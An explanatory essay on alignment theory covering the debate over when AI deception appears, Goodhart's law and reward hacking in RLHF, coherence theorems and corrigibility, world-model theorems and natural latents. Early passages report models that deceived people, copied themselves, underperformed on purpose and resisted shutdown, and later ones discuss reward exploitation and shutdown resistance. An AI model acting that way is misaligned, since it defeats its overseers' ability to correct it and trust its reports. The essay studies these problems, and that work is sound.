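Even a careful tester can't fix a problem that hasn't appeared yet. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is, in order to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky guesses that this problem is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that about half the problems of superintelligence appear later. Some may appear only when they are fatal, such as what a system does once it realizes that it really could kill its programmers and get away with it.

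Researchers can try to provoke such problems early, in weaker systems. Yudkowsky says this works only if they foresee all the problems that matter, manage to trigger them, and find solutions that still hold for the real problems. He expects training against a toy version of a problem to produce a patch that a superintelligence would break.

Christiano thinks the example proves less than it seems to, because people can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they are in trouble whatever other problems exist. If they solve it, they can study the other problems in systems that no longer hide them.

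By 2025 researchers could observe much of this behaviour. Carlsmith lists models that deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately underperformed or resisted being shut down. In his reading, they mostly did so for goals people can recognize, such as finishing the task or staying helpful, and seldom for strange long-term aims of their own. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog bases a research plan on the hope that this will continue. Its central hypothesis is that if an early system is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique can probably reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs.

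These observations support Christiano's side of the argument, because deception appeared in systems too weak to do lasting damage, and people can now experiment on it. But they don't refute Yudkowsky's guess about the order. If deception turns out to come early, more than half of the problems may still lie ahead. Researchers may also have missed some of the deception that occurred.

In point 15, Yudkowsky adds that the late problems may arrive together. He expects sharp gains in ability, which would break many of the assumptions behind earlier alignment work at once, leaving no time to repair them one by one. He compares this to human evolution, in which technology and culture changed very quickly compared with genes. Christiano thinks he is wrong about the sharp gains and prefers the comparison to animal breeding, since breeders choose the traits they want and can watch the results. But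 Christiano also thinks AI could go from doing a small part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, which is slower than Yudkowsky expects but would still leave little time for research.

### Why the reason matters

Suppose engineers have found that every system they tested follows instructions, and they want to know whether the next one will. They can assume it resembles the others, or they can work out why those systems follow instructions and check that the cause will still be present. The second method is better when they know the new system is different. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of cognition could let people predict, from laboratory tests, what an AI would do with a real chance to seize power, but they stress that the theory itself would be untested in that situation.

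Their warning applies even to Newton's mechanics, the usual example of a good theory in this debate. At the orbital speed of 7.9 km/s, Newton's formula for kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, is wrong by about one part in two billion. At half the speed of light it is about 19% too low, and at nine-tenths of the speed of light the true energy is more than three times as large. Astronomers had very little evidence of this problem, and the most important clue was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who will destroy the Earth if it botches a delivery at a large fraction of the speed of light. In that scenario, a regulator would have to stop scientists who had centuries of successful predictions behind them because of a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

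So people need to know both why a pattern holds and how far that explanation applies. Without an explanation, they don't know which conditions the pattern depends on, so they can't check whether those conditions will hold. This conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's pessimism about the odds, and it doesn't rule out extrapolating by small steps, since smaller steps rely less on the explanation.

### What the limit is

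Let $c(a)$ be the capability of a system $a$, $c_m$ the capability of its makers, and $c_s$ the highest level at which they could run a misaligned system and survive. The superintelligent limit is the region where $c(a)$ is much greater than both $c_m$ and $c_s$. A claim holds in the limit if people could rely on it throughout that region. This notation only defines the terms, since nobody has a single scale for capability and a system can be far ahead of people at one thing and behind at another.

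The word "limit" comes from mathematics, where it often involves letting a quantity grow without end, but a real superintelligence would be finite. So a theorem about infinite computing power is useful only if someone can also show that it is nearly true of machines people might build.

Three kinds of claim can hold in this region, and people easily run them together:

- A universal claim is true of every agent, weak or strong: $\forall a\,P(a)$. *We are confused about agency* compares such claims to thermodynamics, which limits what any living thing can do, however it works.
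- A threshold claim is true of every agent above some level of capability: $\exists c^*\,\forall a\,\big(c(a)\ge c^* \Rightarrow P(a)\big)$. For example, any tic-tac-toe player that wants to avoid losing and can search the whole game will never lose.
- An asymptotic claim is never exactly true but becomes more accurate as capability grows. If $e(a)$ is the size of the error, then $e(a)\le \varepsilon(c(a))$ for some $\varepsilon$ that shrinks towards zero. Chess engines tend to play closer to perfect chess as they become stronger, though none plays it perfectly.

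The difference matters most when weighing evidence. One exception among today's systems refutes a universal claim, but it counts against a threshold claim only if someone has shown that today's systems are past the threshold. For example, a child losing at tic-tac-toe is no evidence against the claim that players who can search the whole game never have to lose. Threshold claims are therefore easy to protect from evidence, so anyone who makes one should say roughly where the threshold is. An asymptotic claim predicts a trend, which people can look for in systems of increasing ability. But the trend might stop or reverse before systems reach superintelligence, and there is little reason to expect otherwise without an explanation of what drives it.

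All organisms face the same thermodynamic limits, but they also share DNA, a mechanism that nobody could derive from thermodynamics. Agents may also face the same hard limits, yet work in quite different ways. A universal law could then be true and still leave out what a designer most wants to know about a particular system.

### Robust definitions

A law can hold in the limit only if its terms still mean the right thing there. John Wentworth explains this requirement in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, they got a few big lumps of steel.

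Wentworth applies this to an AI that learns from people's labels of good and bad outcomes. If people sometimes label bad things as good, a system that optimizes hard for the labels will produce bad things that look good. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a goal that only resembles the labelled one, and then optimize hard for that. In both cases, the imperfect target may work well enough until a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts similarly selects for thoughts that pass the detector, whether or not they are bad.

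He calls a definition that survives this pressure a "True Name". His main example is an engineer who worries that a device gives away its internal signals by radio. The engineer makes sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but an adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the radio signal had zero mutual information with the internal signals, no adversary could have learned anything from it.

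A small case shows the difference. Let the secret $S$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let the device leak $L=S^2$. The average of $S$ is zero and so is the average of $SL=S^3$, so the correlation between the secret and the leak is exactly zero. But an adversary who sees $L=0$ knows that the secret is 0. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence at all:

$$I(S;L)=\sum_{s,l}p(s,l)\log_2\frac{p(s,l)}{p(s)\,p(l)}.$$

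The mutual information between the secret and the leak is about 0.92 bits here. It is zero only when $p(s,l)=p(s)p(l)$ for every pair of values, which means that seeing the leak doesn't change the probability of any value of the secret. In that case, greater intelligence doesn't help the adversary, because the leak contains no information about the secret. The result holds for every adversary, and the proof doesn't require anyone to imagine their tricks.

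The guarantee covers only the signal in the definition. If the device also gives off heat that depends on the secret, or an engineer sells the design, the adversary may still learn the secret. A robust definition removes one kind of guesswork, but the engineer still has to decide whether the model includes every channel.

A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in the physical world it almost certainly isn't. Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems come from bad generalization, and approximation as such is harmless. Suppose a proxy $\hat u$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $u$ for every possible option. Let $\hat x$ be the option with the best proxy score and $x^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

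$$u(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat u(\hat x)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat u(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;u(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

If a proxy's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every option, then however hard anyone optimizes it, they lose at most $2\varepsilon$. The harm from small leaks is also bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, a leak of a millionth of a bit can improve an adversary's chance of guessing the secret by at most about 0.06 percentage points. The hard part is knowing that the error is small for every option, including those nobody has looked at.

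Wentworth suggests that we should be able to recognize a robust definition because it keeps turning up in different places. The real test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He admits that people sometimes succeed without a robust definition. For example, they used one-time pads, a kind of unbreakable code, before anyone could prove them secure. But they also repeatedly used insecure codes, and without a definition they couldn't tell which codes were secure.

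For alignment, Wentworth wants robust definitions of optimizers, goals, and human values, or of something that identifies those values. Critics doubt that every useful concept has a robust definition. Nobody expects a mathematical definition of a crab, for example. A clean definition may also capture something people don't care about.

Carlsmith questions whether safety needs concepts that stay accurate when an AI maximizes them. Recognizing a cat in an unusual picture takes a less exact concept than producing the most catlike picture possible. He wants AI systems to use their concept of honesty in the first way, to reject dishonest actions, rather than as something to maximize. An AI could then have a slightly inhuman idea of honesty and still reject the same actions as an honest person in every case that matters.

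This lowers the standard considerably, provided the system isn't looking for ways past its own filter. If it also pursues some distant goal, it may settle on whatever harmful plan the filter happens to allow, a danger Carlsmith acknowledges as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Searching for such a plan puts optimization pressure on the filter. His proposal therefore works best for systems that have few ways to seize power or little to gain from it. He is thinking less of the superintelligent limit than of AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research.

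### Choosing the best of a million

Goodhart's law leaves open whether a measure will fail and how badly. A simple model shows what both depend on. Each option has a true value $V$ and an error $X$, and people see only the score $U=V+X$. They look at $n$ options and choose the one with the highest score, so $n$ measures the optimization pressure.

Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A high score is then equally likely to come from either part, so an option that scores $u$ has an expected true value of $u/2$. The score itself has standard deviation $\sqrt2$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, then

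$$E[V_{\text{winner}}]=\frac{\sqrt2\,m_n}{2}=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}.$$

For 1,000 options, $m_n$ is about 3.24, so the winner's expected true value is 2.3. For a million options, $m_n$ is about 4.86, and the expected true value rises to 3.4. The winner's expected score is twice its expected true value, but searching more options still finds better ones.

Now suppose the error changes slightly, so that it is the same as before in only 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the remaining case something goes badly wrong, and the error is at least 100. It then exceeds any given $x > 100$ with probability $(100/x)^2$. This error is heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme values are far more common than under a normal or even an exponential distribution. An option with an error of at least 100 beats all the ordinary ones, whatever its true value. The winner is a sensible choice only if no such option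 is present, which has probability $0.9999^n$, so the winner's expected true value is close to $0.9999^n\,m_n/\sqrt2$.

| Options searched | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With a million options, the winner in the second case scores about 1,800 on average but is worth no more than an option picked at random.

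A tester who tries ten rounds of 100 options has a 90% chance of seeing no large error, in which case the results look the same as they would in the harmless case. After seeing no large error in 1,000 options, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate. Better statistical methods can't fix this without more data. To catch such errors by sampling alone, the tester would have to examine about as many options as the system will later search.

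The error in this example is easy to recognize, so an alert tester would throw out the score of 1,800. But a plan that looks excellent because it deceives the people who judge it may not have a suspicious score.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. They consider all options that score above a threshold $t$ and let $t$ rise. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the overall average:

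$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=E[V].$$

If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. These results also cover choosing the best of $n$, because once the runner-up's score is fixed at $t$, the winner is a random option that scores above $t$. But they give only the limits. In the table, the heavy-tailed case still looks good at 1,000 options, and we can't determine from the limit theorem alone where the decline begins.

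Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers use people's ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to score well. To keep the language model from exploiting mistakes in the scores, they penalize it for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the KL divergence, $\sum P\log(P/Q)$, where $P$ is the new behaviour and $Q$ is the original.

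With a heavy-tailed error this penalty may not help. Suppose the new model raises the probability of answers that score above $t$ to $k/t$. Its average score goes up by at least about $k$, and for large $t$ the penalty is close to

$$\frac{k}{t}\log\frac{k/t}{Q(\text{score}>t)}.$$

If the original chance of such a score is $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, then for $k=10$ and $t$ equal to a million the penalty is only about 0.0003. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the penalty is about 10. With the heavy tail, a model can therefore stay almost identical to the original, give an extremely high-scoring answer once in 100,000 times, and earn a large average reward without being any more useful.

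Kwa and colleagues point out that such models exist but that training won't necessarily find them. They also tested two open reward models to see which kind of tail they had. They scored 30,000 random strings and, for the larger model, 16,000 answers from a chatbot, then searched for strings with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. The search found no scores high enough to exploit. But there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings and they could search only a tiny fraction of them, so their test has the same weakness as the tester's ten rounds and couldn't rule out a heavier tail further out.

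A light tail isn't enough, because real errors are seldom independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error is zero on average for every true value and never heavy-tailed. The true value is normal with standard deviation 1. Mediocre options, those with a true value between $-1$ and $1$, have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and the rest have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre options, so searching harder can't raise the winner's true value much above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection favours the top of the mediocre range.) They suspect that some kind of dependence explains why optimizing light-tailed reward models still made the results worse in earlier experiments.

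Developers can design a reward that rules out runaway scores. If they cap it at 10, they know without searching any strings that no model can earn an average of 1,000. But the cap can introduce a new mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that, with a capped reward, would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

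## Candidate laws of agency and what each one proves

Agent-foundations researchers want results about agents that are as dependable as a cap on a reward. The three main candidates are coherence theorems, which constrain an agent's preferences; world-model theorems, which show what a capable agent must have learned; and the theory of natural latents, which gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

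### Coherence theorems

Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online encyclopedia page, credits Steve Omohundro with observing that such an agent will waste a lot of money on taxis. If each ride costs 20 dollars and the agent values each move at more than that, it will ride from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Oakland, then back to San Jose. It is now 60 dollars poorer and has the same reason to leave as before. With a fare of $f$ per ride, it loses $3fk$ in $k$ rounds.

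Philosophers call this a money pump. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the agent pays only once. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It swaps A for C and C for B at no cost, then pays a small sum to get A back.

If an agent has no such cycles and can compare any two options, we can list its options from worst to best and number them. The numbers are a utility function. For choices that involve chance, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

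- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after we mix each of them with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

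Such an agent has a utility function $u$ such that it likes X at least as much as Y exactly when $E[u(X)]\ge E[u(Y)]$. Suppose the taxi passenger now ranks Oakland first and San Jose last, and we give those cities utilities of 1 and 0. If the passenger is indifferent between San Francisco and a gamble with a 60% chance of Oakland and a 40% chance of San Jose, then San Francisco has a utility of 0.6. We can now predict every choice the passenger makes between gambles over the three cities. For example, the passenger must prefer San Francisco to a coin flip between the other two.

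The usual argument about superintelligence starts from the idea that a very capable system will not throw away things it cares about, and concludes that the system will act as if it maximized expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such a system would gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with most goals. The theorem is a universal claim, true of anything that meets its four conditions. The claim that a superintelligence would meet them is a threshold claim and needs its own support.

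Even an agent that meets all four conditions may not be dangerous. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact sequence of events the agent brings about and 0 to everything else. The passenger who rides in circles, for example, may be maximizing a preference for taxi rides. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids this by assuming that the agent cares only about the state of the world at one final time. A commenter on the post objected that people move from the harmless claim that a system can be represented as a utility maximizer to the worrying claim that it works like one internally. The objection is fair, because anyone predicting that a system will seize resources has to assume something about what it cares about, and the theorem doesn't supply that assumption.

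*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation, so an agent with limited resources may do better not to attempt it. Logical induction relaxes a requirement on beliefs that is similarly hard to compute.

### The dispute over completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that none of the theorems people cite proves what they want it to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions to a utility function but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy beats it in every possible state of the world, but it assumes that preferences are complete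 and transitive. Money pumps do connect preferences to losses, but they are arguments rather than theorems, and they rest on premises about how an agent chooses when offered a series of trades.

Thornley thinks the premise fails for completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

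A trader could try to exploit the gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. If it starts with A, it may swap A for B and then B for A⁻, losing a dollar and getting nothing in return.

But its preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. Thornley's agent follows a rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A⁻ and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A only if it can later get something no worse than A. If an option better than that one is also available at that point, transitivity guarantees that it isn't worse than A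 either.

If an agent picks at random when it has no preference, an exploiter can push it across any gap in whichever direction is profitable. This doesn't work on an agent that follows Thornley's rule. The rule's drawback is that the agent's choice between B and A⁻ depends on what it held earlier. After giving up A, it acts as if it preferred B to A⁻. A long series of trades could close many of its gaps and leave it acting much like an agent with complete preferences.

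Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump of this kind, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those three arguments don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth once thought that gaps in preferences were harmless. *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses a financial market as one example. Nobody can reliably take money from an efficient market, but the market has no utility function, because what it will trade depends on how past trades have spread wealth among the traders. Wentworth showed that a finite set of preferences without cycles is equivalent to a committee whose members each maximize a utility function and can each veto any change. The committee has a gap wherever its members disagree.

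He and Lorell withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Soares persuaded Wentworth that such a committee wastes opportunities. Their example is two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza and can each veto a swap:

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they have, and the average utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they both promise not to use the veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages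 rise to 2 and 2.5.

How often David should promise to give way depends on the odds. If they have anchovy three times out of four, giving way every time would lower his average from 2.5 to 2.25. He should instead give way at random one time in three, which raises his average to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. When the contract removes both vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and a single utility function can represent that ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them.

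Wentworth and Lorell call the argument informal and list several weak points. John and David ignore future trades when they veto a swap but plan ahead when they sign the contract. The argument also assumes that the two agree on how likely each offer is and that their bargaining doesn't break down. Thornley's rule suggests a further problem. The pair loses out because it refuses every swap across a gap, but an agent with gaps doesn't have to refuse. Under Thornley's rule, it could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without a contract, since it would never end up with something worse than it gave up. The example shows that one way of acting on incomplete preferences is wasteful, and Wentworth and Lorell would have to show the same for the others.

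The dispute matters for corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. Thornley has proposed building agents with a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, so that they have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. If capable agents tend to close their gaps, this corrigibility might not last as they approach superintelligence.

Some recent work treats incomplete preferences as normal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data developers use to align AI systems, because people who compare two answers usually have to pick one even when neither is better. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. In this approach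 a whole family $\mathcal U$ of utility functions represents the agent, which likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

$$E[u(X)]\ge E[u(Y)]\quad\text{for every }u\in\mathcal U.$$

This is Wentworth's committee with chance added. Dropping the completeness axiom therefore still leaves a mathematical law, but a weaker one that allows many more kinds of agent.

### World-model theorems

A utility function and a set of probabilities can fit an agent that knows nothing about the world, such as one that acts completely at random. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked instead what an agent must have learned about its real environment to succeed in it. Their paper is *General agents contain world models*, and the conference version is titled *General agents need world models*.

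The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. The agent is given a goal, which can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

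The theorem applies to an agent that does nearly as well as possible on every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less:

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\text{policy }\pi\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

This is the regret condition, where $\delta$ is the largest fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent may lose. Suppose a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the best strategy works 80% of the time and $\delta=0.1$, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

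An observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, but the observer doesn't. The observer asks the robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than $r$ times. The observer repeats this for different values of $r$ and watches which button the robot presses.

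| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Best button |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect robot switches buttons at $r=3$. An observer can infer from this, without looking inside the robot, that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at $r=30$, and the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

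An imperfect robot gives less away. If $\delta=0.5$, it only has to avoid a choice that is less than half as good as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered estimate $\hat P$ is still at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, the limits are:

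| Maximum goal depth $n$ | Largest error, $\delta=0.1$ | Largest error, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The limit on the model's error roughly halves each time the goals become four times as long, so even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a good model if it can pursue very long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step, whose behaviour needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door now, so it would press the same one whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

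They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals and so violated the regret condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank at about the rate in the theorem.

This is the clearest asymptotic law of the three candidates, because the theorem gives both the rate of improvement and the reason for it. If a superintelligence can carry out long plans in an environment like this, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of that environment. Richens and colleagues hope people could extract the model and use it to check whether a plan is safe.

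That use works poorly for rare events, which may be the ones a safety engineer cares about most. For a transition with probability 0.001, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

The most serious objection is that no realistic agent satisfies the regret condition for long goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves this for any imperfect agent that chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and the goal alone. For any $\delta$ below 1, such an agent violates the condition on some sufficiently long goal, because small mistakes multiply. If an agent is 1% worse than the best policy at each step, then after 69 steps it is less than half as likely to succeed as that policy.

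Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. The agent then has to do well only on goals that test that transition, and the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big),\qquad \delta<0.5.$$

For the same probability of 0.3, with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives 0.03 instead of 0.07. But for a fixed $\delta$ the second term doesn't shrink as goals get longer, and by $n=1{,}000$ the earlier limit is slightly better. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input. That is fine for a test environment but a serious limitation where the agent knows more about the world than its overseers do.

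In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two other assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and for agents that can't fully see which state they are in. Cifuentes also showed that for deterministic agents that see everything, either-or goals with two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$, faster than in the original bound.

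Whether the theorem extends to hidden states depends on how we state the goals. An agent that has to reach a certain state needs to know how likely that is, even if it can't tell when it gets there, but one that only has to see a certain thing may not need to know. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent with goals about what it sees can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about those states. Developers often have to train systems on what they and the system can observe, so the theorem may apply least well where a hidden failure would matter most. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had limited time, because the proof lets it move at random for as long as it needs.

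Critics could also complain that "contains a world model" overstates the result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, and that any policy could count as containing a world model implicitly. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the information is in the agent's behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that it sits in a separate part of a network where researchers could find it. They reply that their result is still stronger than one that assumes rational beliefs, because anyone can measure whether an agent succeeds.

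### Natural latents

Extracting a model is useful only if people can understand it. An AI might predict the same events as we do but use concepts we don't have. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this can't happen. A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Take one biased coin and two batches of 1,000 flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over the two batches if it meets two conditions:

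- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither batch tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: we can work out $\Lambda$ from either batch alone. In symbols, $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits and $\varepsilon$ is small.

The coin's bias meets both conditions, at least approximately. If we know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. Either batch alone also lets us estimate the bias to within about 0.016, the standard error for 1,000 flips, $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$. If we counted 611 heads in one batch and 590 in the other, for example, the two estimates would be nearly the same. No batch determines the bias exactly, so the natural latent is the bias to limited precision.

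Other summaries fail one of the conditions. A list of the first 1,000 flips satisfies mediation, because someone who has the list learns nothing more from the first batch. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. Whether most flips were heads is usually clear from either batch, so that summary is close to redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because even after we learn that most flips were heads, seeing 900 heads in one batch makes about 900 in the other much more likely than 600.

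Now suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two batches. Alice thinks in terms of the bias. Bob may use any latent he likes, provided it also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent must determine Alice's, so that

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in the two conditions. If Bob thinks about how the metal in the coin is distributed, then someone who knows his latent can work out the bias. The same goes if he simply memorizes the first batch. The only way the batches can share information is through Bob's latent, and Alice's concept is information that both batches contain.

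The converse also holds. Bob could use either batch itself as his latent. For Alice's concept to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. So, given these assumptions, natural latents are the only concepts with this guarantee.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a case where someone knows nothing about the bias beforehand and asks only whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. Seeing the other batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

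Temperature is a more physical example. In a box of gas, every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Before long, even a superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements could base its predictions only on the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume. If we know the number of molecules and the volume, we can use temperature instead of energy. We can measure nearly the same temperature in any small region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one region barely helps us predict a distant one. A mind with completely different concepts would still have to keep track of temperature, or something equivalent, to predict how the regions are correlated.

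The theorem doesn't depend on how Bob's mind works or how clever he is, so a concept that is natural in this sense should survive even a large gain in intelligence. The theorem could also help with the diamond problem, in which a machine has to keep counting diamonds after it learns new physics. Wentworth and Lorell argue that scientists can protect a concept against future theories in the same way. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory explains everything that connects them, then the new theory's latents must determine the old natural latent.

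The assumption that the two agents make the same predictions is the hardest to defend for a superintelligence, whose predictions ought to be better than ours. It is plausible for the gas, because chaos prevents anyone from predicting much better than the temperature allows. Alice and Bob also need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. Still, these arguments work best for quantities that people already understand well, and they offer little reassurance where the AI sees patterns that we have missed.

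Natural latents may also fail to exist. Suppose two fair coins show the same side 90% of the time. Neither coin determines anything about the other with certainty, so no exact natural latent connects them. If we take the first coin as the latent, seeing the second still leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the first. Many concepts people care about could be like this. A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* argued that love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. Wentworth and Lorell can answer that they plan to look for any good alignment target among the AI's concepts, which doesn't have to be human values as a whole. But they have not yet named a target and shown that it is natural.

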